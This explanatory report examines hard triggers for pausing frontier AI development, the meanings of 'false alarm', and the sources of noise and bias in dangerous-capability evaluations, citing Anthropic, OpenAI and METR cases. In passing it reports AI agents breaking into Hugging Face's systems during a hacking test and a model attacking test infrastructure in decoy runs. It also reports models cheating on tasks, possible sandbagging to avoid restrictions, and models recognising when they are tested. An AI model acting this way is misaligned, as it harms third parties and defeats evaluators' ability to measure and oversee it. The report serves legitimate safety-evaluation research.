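# False alarms and the cost of automatic pauses triggered by noisy AI risk indicators

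## The argument against automatic pauses and the terms it uses

An automatic pause stops the training or release of an AI model as soon as a measurement of the model's dangers passes a threshold the developer set in advance. Supporters doubt that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, will stop voluntarily when stopping is expensive. Critics answer that the measurements are unreliable and that automatic pauses will halt work on models that pose no danger.

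Suppose a developer tests each new model on 100 hacking tasks during training and has committed to stop training if the model solves more than 60. One model solves 61. Training stops, the computers sit idle or do other work, and the launch is delayed until the company has stronger safeguards. Training would have continued if the model had solved one task fewer. Nobody at the company believes that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 61 tasks, and engineers who repeated the test the next day might well get 58.

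### Risk indicators and thresholds

The developer wants to know whether criminals could use the model to bring down, say, a hospital's network, but nobody can measure that risk directly. The number of solved tasks is a risk indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for the risk. Sixty is the threshold, the value that triggers a prescribed response.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that a threshold can be based on. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure but only a loose guide to danger. A model's capabilities, which developers measure with tests like the hacking tasks, are a closer guide. An estimate of the risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of some harm, would be the ideal basis, but Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to settle decisions.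 They advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help set them.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks, the policies they publish for handling catastrophic risks, have mostly used capability thresholds. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original wording also required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

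OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, whose top level is called Critical. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026), a model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets when given only a general goal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that point.

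Neither policy contained a hard trigger in the strict sense, meaning a rule that starts the response when the threshold is crossed, with no further decision by anyone. OpenAI's definition of Critical describes an ability and gives no score, so people have to judge from many test results whether a model has it. That judgement can take weeks. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, and paused some work on it. The company concluded that the model met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

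Other thresholds start only a review. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, but need not stop training. A false alarm at such a threshold leads to some unnecessary testing. If the same threshold were a hard trigger, a false alarm would cause a pause, which may cover training, evaluation, internal use or release and last from a day to many months.

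*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, is the published proposal closest to a hard trigger. It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits never to exceed. The example given is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally a regulator would set this figure, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic aircraft failures (fewer than one per billion flight hours).

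Experts then translate the tolerance into tasks a model can be tested on. They might use repeated rounds of structured polling to work out which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to manage before a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large listed company rose by ten percentage points. Success on those tasks becomes a "key risk indicator" with a threshold. The developer pairs it with a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work and has its own required minimum, the control threshold. If a model crosses the risk threshold and the safeguards cannot meet the control threshold, the developer must pause development until they do. Any two of the three values (tolerance, risk threshold, control threshold) determine the third.

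Under this scheme, development pauses only if a model scores high and its safeguards fall short. An error in either measurement can cause an unnecessary pause, since a test may overstate the model's skill or understate the strength of the safeguards.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A threshold on an imperfect indicator sorts models into four groups. The counts below are invented, for 200 models of which 20 are dangerous.

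| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above threshold** | Hit: 18 | False alarm: 9 |
| **Score at or below threshold** | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 171 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe models that set it off, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 18 of 27, or about 67%. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Here only 5% of safe models set off the alarm, but a third of alarms are false because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. The base rate is the share of all tested models that are dangerous, here 10%. A spurious pause is one triggered by a false alarm.

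Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the developer raises it from 60 tasks to 70, fewer safe models will set off the alarm, but it will miss more of the dangerous ones. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, quote a member of the public who made this point about training compute, saying that if the number is too low, too many models face extra scrutiny each year, and if it is too high, the threshold becomes "a decorative measure". Only a better test reduces both errors at once. The table also depends on someone being able to establish whether the danger was real, which is often disputed with AI models.

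### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument against hard triggers has five premises.

1. Scores on dangerous-capability tests are noisy.
2. Where real dangers are rare and developers test often, false alarms will be common.
3. Each pause is costly.
4. Repeated false alarms destroy people's trust in the trigger.
5. Lost trust and mounting cost lead developers or regulators to loosen the trigger.

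The conclusion is that hard triggers on noisy scores do more harm than good. If the scores are noisy, real dangers are rare and each pause is costly, the triggers would be expensive. False alarms would also make people lose trust in the rule and loosen it, which would remove the protection it was meant to provide. Someone who accepts that false alarms will be common can still reject the conclusion by denying that pauses are costly or that people respond to false alarms by weakening the rule.

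Nobody in the debate over frontier frameworks defends all five premises in this form. Holden Karnofsky comes closest. He helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic and argued for loosening its policy. He gives a personal account of his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

Objectors can point to Anthropic's own experience as evidence that the indicators are noisy. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available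 by the time such studies finish. The company switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This objection is somewhat different from premise 1. A score can be the same on every run and still not show whether the model is dangerous. Both problems produce false alarms, but repeating the test fixes only the problem in premise 1.

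Experts outside industry also doubt the tests, so the worry about noisy results is not just an industry excuse. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply received a mean rating of 1.21. Respondents from the private sector agreed with it less (0.67) than the others (1.46).

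Premise 2 is arithmetic, and neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky argues from it. Koessler and colleagues come close to doing so when they warn that developers tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. This can make their thresholds too strict, because the people who would misuse a model may never get access to it, or society may have strengthened its defences.

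Karnofsky's case rests mostly on cost and credibility. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models against theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to meet that standard in time were to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He argues that large commercial sacrifices for small gains in safety provoke a backlash and discredit the policy that requires them. In today's politics, he writes, pausing alone to raise the alarm would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist" while Anthropic's rivals gained.

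Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 by removing its commitment to pause. It still describes which safeguards should accompany which capabilities, but as a recommendation to the whole industry, and it set itself public goals that it does not treat as binding. The company attributed the change to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone, and did not cite a run of false alarms.

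### The case for commitment in advance

One reason for a hard trigger is that the people who would otherwise decide whether to pause have a stake in the launch. When the model solves 61 tasks, its developers can find many reasons to carry on: the margin is tiny, some of the tasks may have leaked into the training data, a competitor will launch next month. Some of these reasons may be true, but a company has strong incentives, as Koessler and colleagues put it, to argue in hindsight that its risk estimates are acceptable. If the company has to set a limit in advance, it cannot adjust that limit to fit the result.

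Noise strengthens the case for automatic pauses as well as the case against them. Decision-makers can use a score's uncertainty as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome result, so a worse test leaves more room for wishful thinking when pauses are discretionary. Replacing the automatic trigger with human judgement removes some spurious pauses but will also turn some hits into misses.

A trigger can do good without ever going off, because a company that expects to stop at a certain level of capability has a reason to build its safeguards before it gets there. Karnofsky criticizes rigid commitments but credits the old policy with this effect. Making models resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get round their safety training, took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the resistance it did without something very like the policy.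 A tally of true and false pauses would leave that benefit out. But Karnofsky says the target has to be both ambitious and achievable, and that when staff see no way of reaching it, it distorts their priorities and their assessment of risk.

Campos and colleagues worry that without a fixed limit, the risk can rise a little with each release as models grow more capable and safeguards lag behind, and no single release looks like the moment to stop. They also partly address the cost of delay. Developers can model the risks, set the thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need before the final training run, which is most of the work. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers then remain for the period when delay is expensive.

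The protection a commitment gives depends on who can change it. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied up before he heard the Sirens. A critic in the same discussion objects that nobody has committed to pausing if they "can simply change the commitment any time". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise treats the revision as abandoning earlier commitments. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances well enough to be bound by them.

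Supporters of thresholds also concede that a fixed limit, while it prevents a company from loosening the standard, gives it more reason to distort the measurement. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get low figures. Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside a company, where staff writing a risk report under the old policy would constantly have had to argue that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were sufficient, because any other finding had such severe consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and have each judge only one step of the path to harm.

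### What experts wanted to follow a breach

Schuett and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts to take a survey in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The researchers conclude that most participants wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but that the experts did not agree on what else companies should do.

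The mean answer was 0.00 on a strict rule, such as one that forbids deploying any system whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. Using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development drew weak support, with a mean of 0.50, and the second-widest spread of opinion among all 98 statements.

Support for a pause rose when the question included safeguards. The experts favoured pausing development and deployment (mean 0.83) if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place. They supported this slightly more than public disclosure (0.81), so they agreed more about responses than the overall conclusion suggests. Support for a pause reached 1.27 for "red lines", capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts answered before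 any of the 2026 pauses, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether a pause should begin without a human decision.

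## What counts as a false alarm when the danger is uncertain

People often disagree about whether an alarm was false, partly because there is little evidence and partly because they use "false alarm" to mean four different things.

### Four meanings of the term

A model solves 61 hacking tasks, one more than its threshold allows, and training stops. A critic who calls this a false alarm may mean that random measurement error pushed the score over the threshold, and that the model would average 57 if engineers ran the test many times.

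The critic may instead mean a proxy error, where the score is accurate but the model lacks the ability that the score is meant to indicate. The model does solve 61 tasks and would do so again if retested, but the tasks are small puzzles, and it would fail on a hospital's network.

An alarm is early if the model doesn't yet have the dangerous ability but it or its successor will within months. A finished model can become more dangerous without further training if people find better ways to use it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports that the model invented citations and lost track of constraints in long sessions, which made it less useful to biologists. Anthropic expects that better software around the model and better prompting could largely fix both problems.

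Finally, people call an alarm false when no harm followed it, though the lack of harm has several possible explanations. The model may have been safe all along. A criminal may have tried to use it against a hospital and failed only because the hospital had repaired a security flaw the day before, which would be a near miss. Or the pause itself may have prevented an attack.

The choice between these meanings can greatly change the number of false alarms. Imagine a register of 20 alarms. Three were measurement errors and five were proxy errors, and none of those eight models was dangerous or about to become so. Four alarms were early. In the other eight cases, the model had the dangerous ability, and harm followed in two.

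| An alarm counts as false if... | False alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the model's true score was below the threshold | 3 | 15% |
| the model lacked the ability and was not about to gain it | 8 | 40% |
| the model lacked the ability on the day | 12 | 60% |
| no harm followed | 18 | 90% |

A defender of automatic pauses could quote 15% and a critic 90%, and both would be describing the same register.

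Under the most useful definition, an alarm is false if the danger that the threshold represents was absent when the alarm went off. This covers proxy errors and most measurement errors. It excludes the unusual case in which the developer set the threshold too high and a dangerous model scored above it only by luck.

Under this definition, an alarm also isn't false just because no harm followed, since the pause may have prevented it. Otherwise, a perfect trigger, one that went off only for dangerous models and always in time, would have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

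Whether an early alarm, one that comes before the model has the dangerous ability, counts as false depends on what the developer meant the threshold to mark. If the threshold marks an ability the model has now, an early alarm is false. An alert threshold is a lower value that triggers closer examination. It marks an ability that is approaching, so an early alarm is correct. But the developer has to say beforehand how early is acceptable, because otherwise it can excuse any mistaken alarm as a warning about some future model.

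### How four findings turned out

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

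At that point a proxy error was quite possible. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and on the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

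These results led OpenAI to conclude on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the release later that month confirms this finding. The alarm was therefore true, and OpenAI established this in less than four weeks. The finding still involved some judgement, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and its published examples come from a few.

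Google's alarm in 2025 was designed to go off early. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, quoted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), Google reported that the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattack. The full threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level, was for help that would cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might reach that level "in the next few months" and sped up its work on safeguards.

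Google claimed in the alert that the level might be close. Anyone who takes the alert to mean that Gemini could already give such help would count it as false, but Google's actual claim can be tested only against the record of later Gemini models. Even then, "next few months" has no exact end, so either side could cite a model that reached the level a year later. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided how to determine the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond.

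Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, company policy required these safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold, in this case the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the tasks used as stand-ins for that ability, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

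According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had decided before the launch to introduce the safeguards early, partly to gain practice. The safeguards consisted of more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers. Opus 4 launched with these in place, so the alarm caused no pause. A pause might have followed if the safeguards had not been ready, because Anthropic's commitment to pause was still in force.

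Karnofsky remarked that compelling evidence of high risk was still missing nine months later. The company could not show that the risk was low either, so the missing evidence does not settle whether the alarm was false. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the weapons threshold with two, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the old threshold and applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology test that includes images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, and treated it as having done so by default.

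In September 2026 Anthropic went further and judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did have CB-1 capabilities. If so, the alarm over Opus 4 was either true or at most sixteen months early. Nobody has shown which. Because the threshold is meant to mark a present ability, an alarm that came sixteen months early would count as false.

CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 came close to this ability but did not reach it. The best evidence that it had reached it came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences for rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have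 taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

However, Mythos 5 rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them. Anthropic could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

Later assessments have supported the negative finding. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but they worried that the judgement might rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had reported no independent check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed about the November model. In the comparable exercise for that model, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

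Without waiting for the CB-2 alarm, Anthropic added new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. False alarms from these filters are easily confused with false alarms at a threshold. Anthropic had favoured broad coverage to launch sooner, and planned to make the filters more precise afterwards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The filters had been blocking too many harmless requests, but this has no bearing on whether the model had crossed CB-2.

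In three of these cases, Astra, Gemini and Opus 4, a developer raised an alarm, and none is known to have been a measurement error. If an alarm is false whenever the model lacked the full ability at the time, Gemini's was false and Opus 4's may have been. Judged only by whether a catastrophe followed, all three were false, including the one for a model that could break out of a hardened browser.

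### What a successful pause leaves unknown

After a pause, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Effective safeguards also make a year without visible harm weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose assessors think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing visible harm in its first year on the market. If the company releases the model and no visible harm occurs that year, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 41%. If the company first pauses and adds safeguards that cut the chance of harm to 1%, a year without visible harm lowers the probability only to 49.7%.

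Tests of ability can fill part of this gap. OpenAI learned that Astra could build attacks on companies without needing a criminal to carry one out. Such tests work for hacking because people can run the attack on a computer they control. They work much less well for biological weapons, since no responsible developer will build one to test the design. Possible false alarms about biology are therefore likely to stay unresolved for longer, as the one about Opus 4 has.

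The scope of the pause also affects what a company can test afterward. Its staff can keep testing a finished model that it holds back, but if it stops training, they can examine only the version they had when they stopped, because the more capable model that worried them never exists.

Developers can also replay an incident under changed conditions. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built decoys from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve its task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also concluded from tests run after the break-in that its normal production safeguards would have prevented it. Replays are weaker evidence if the model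 can tell it is being tested, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed this awareness at significant rates.

Once safeguards are in place, developers also have less reason to find out whether the alarm was true. Anthropic writes that when it has the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall view of the risk. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but the company may never identify some of its false alarms, and nobody can calculate a reliable false-alarm rate from its published findings.

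### Pausing unless danger is ruled out

OpenAI in August 2026 and Anthropic in May 2025 both acted because they could not rule out a danger. When that is the rule, uncertainty alone is enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a developer pauses whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and it puts the chance at 20% for each of ten models. If its estimates are accurate, about two of the ten have the ability. All ten trigger a pause, so about eight of the pauses are false alarms.

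Nobody made a mistake in those eight cases, because the developer accepted them in advance in order to catch the other two. Counting them is still necessary to measure the rule's downside. But whether people are applying the rule properly depends on the evidence they had at the time. If it was enough to rule out the danger, they should not have paused.

Whether an alarm goes off can depend on how the rule is worded. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold but close to it. Its 2025 wording required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the same evidence would probably have triggered an alarm under that rule. That alarm would have been false if Anthropic's judgment was right.

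Uncertainty can grow because models improve or because tests stop being informative, as happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic also observed that it takes longer to determine a model's status as models approach the threshold, so uncertainty lasts longest in the cases that matter most. A rule that requires a pause until danger is ruled out therefore penalises developers for poor tests, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger lets them carry on. The first rule gives companies a reason to pay for better evaluations, but also a reason to declare a danger ruled out on weak evidence.

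OpenAI already uses such a rule on a small scale. Its monitoring system tracks what models do during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more practical than one for a whole model because it stops only a single activity and staff can examine a record of what the model did.

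Critics can object that nothing could ever prove such a rule wrong. If further tests reveal the dangerous ability, the rule's supporters will say the alarm was right. If the tests are ambiguous, they will say the danger hasn't been ruled out. If nothing bad happens, they will credit the pause. A company could go on pausing forever, or a regulator could keep a model off the market, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

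The objection is too strong as a general claim, because developers sometimes rule dangers out. Anthropic did so for Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the level below Critical. Outsiders can also dispute a developer's claim that a danger cannot be ruled out, if the developer publishes its evidence. But the objection applies when nobody has said what evidence would be enough to rule out a danger. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it gave no test result or date that would decide this.

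Findings that a model is safe enough can have the same defect. Mowshowitz accepted that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but asked what higher score would have put it above. Developers could address both complaints by publishing, before they test a model, which results would clear it, which would confirm the danger, and a deadline for further tests if the results fall in between. They could do this now for hacking by testing models on new security flaws and hardened systems. For biological weapons, they would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as trials of how much a model helps non-specialists, and experts would still disagree about how much help is too much.

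## How noisy AI evaluation scores are

Premise 1 of the argument against automatic pauses is that scores on dangerous-capability tests are noisy. Random error shrinks as the developer adds tasks, but bias pushes the score in one direction however many tasks there are. The direction of an error matters as much as its size, because upward bias leads to false alarms and downward bias leads to misses.

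### Chance errors and the number of tasks

Any test contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. Suppose a model can solve 45% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the developer's threshold is 50%. A test of 100 such tasks may happen to include 50 or more that the model can solve.

The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a pass rate it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of independent tasks. Here it is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 percentage points. The threshold is one standard error above the model's true rate, so the model will reach it about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the model will reach the threshold less than 0.1% of the time.

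Chance matters much less for models far from the threshold. A model that can solve 30% of such tasks would reach 50% on the 100-task test less than once in 10,000 attempts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the chance error in a score into two parts. One part depends on which tasks are in the test. The other arises because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two attempts per task then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts cuts it by more than two-thirds.

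Repetition probably helps less than that on real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed third half the time, running each of 100 such tasks once gives a score with a standard error of 5 percentage points. METR's usual six runs per task would lower this to about 4.2 points, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 4.1.

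Under the same assumption, two single runs of the same 100 tasks would typically differ by about four points, so a drop from 61 solved tasks one day to 58 the next is normal. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing test results, similarly notes that two runs of one model can differ more than the published scores of two rival models do.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If five tasks involve the same kind of security flaw, a model may solve all five or none, depending on whether it understands the flaw. For groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always solves or fails the whole group.

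Suppose the 100 hacking tasks come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The standard error rises from 5 points to 8.6, and the 45% model now reaches the threshold nearly 30% of the time. With 1,000 tasks in groups of five and the same correlation, it reaches the threshold about 3% of the time.

Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error on three common tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, correcting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's roughly 9,600 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same 250 maths problems in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

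### Errors that more tasks do not fix

If the grader of the hacking test wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, the 45% model will score 50.5% on average, which is above the threshold. Now suppose a second model can solve 55% of the tasks, enough to count as dangerous, but the testers prompt it so badly that it solves only 85% of those. It will score just under 47% on average. The table gives the chance of a wrong result for each model, assuming independent tasks and one attempt at each.

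| Number of tasks | False alarm, fair test | False alarm, lenient grader | Miss, fair test | Miss, bad prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 58% | 13% | 71% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 64% | under 0.1% | 98% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 84% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Adding tasks nearly eliminates both errors on a fair test, but makes them more likely if the test is biased, because the score then settles on the wrong value.

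The automatic graders used in real tests can be too lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. A criminal would care little about either, so a grader that checks whether attacks work would probably be less lenient than this figure suggests.

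Models also cheat by finding ways to pass a task without doing it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation in which an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of this. METR now uses language models and keywords to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check these runs before METR settles the scores.

Leaked tasks also raise scores, but their effect is hard to tell apart from real skill. About 15% of the tasks METR uses to measure software ability are public. In March, METR (2026) recalculated its results without them. Most models' scores barely changed, but the score of Claude Opus 4.6, measured in hours of human work, fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared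 with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, though the drop looks like the result of a leak. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, and the model was also unusually good at other tasks of the same type. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a result. If someone had set a hard trigger at ten hours, the decision to pause would have depended on whether those few tasks were counted.

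Other errors lower the score. A model needs software, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools and passes information to and from the model. METR tries different scaffolds on a small practice set, fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, and later checks that the model was allowed to write enough text to finish. This work, which testers call elicitation, guards against scores that are too low. The full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that tested a model every few days during training would probably have to skip some of that work, so its scores would be more likely to be too low.

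METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures how much the set-up affects scores. METR ran the same tasks with its old software, Vivaria, and with Inspect, an open-source replacement. With the switch to Inspect, GPT-4o's score fell from 9.2 minutes of human work to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, had significantly different scores on the two set-ups, and both did better with Vivaria. When METR repeated the comparison for three models on a revised set of tasks, the differences almost disappeared. However, experienced testers built both set-ups, so the comparison gives no estimate of how much of a model's ability a careless set-up would hide, or how much more users could get out of the model after months of practice.

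Badly written tasks can make scores too low, if confusing instructions cause a capable model to fail, or too high, if a weak model can pass by cheating. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had mistakes.

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might also fail it on purpose to avoid restrictions. The review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the measured scores. Such a review is useful only if the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. Recognising a test can also raise a score, because a model may attempt an attack it would otherwise refuse if it believes the attack is only an exercise.

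### The error in METR's time horizons

METR's main measure of software ability is the time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

METR estimates how long each task takes a human, then has the model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve on which the chance of success at a task of length t is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), with x = β(log h − log t). Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

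METR also reports a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling families of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, so the interval accounts for similarity between tasks as well as variation between attempts. The last row below comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the other rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

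| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

The top of the interval is a little over three times the bottom for Sonnet 3.7 and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to tell the best models apart. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons moved from one hour to four during 2025, a range in which METR's original set had just 14 tasks. A pass rate near 50% on 14 independent tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

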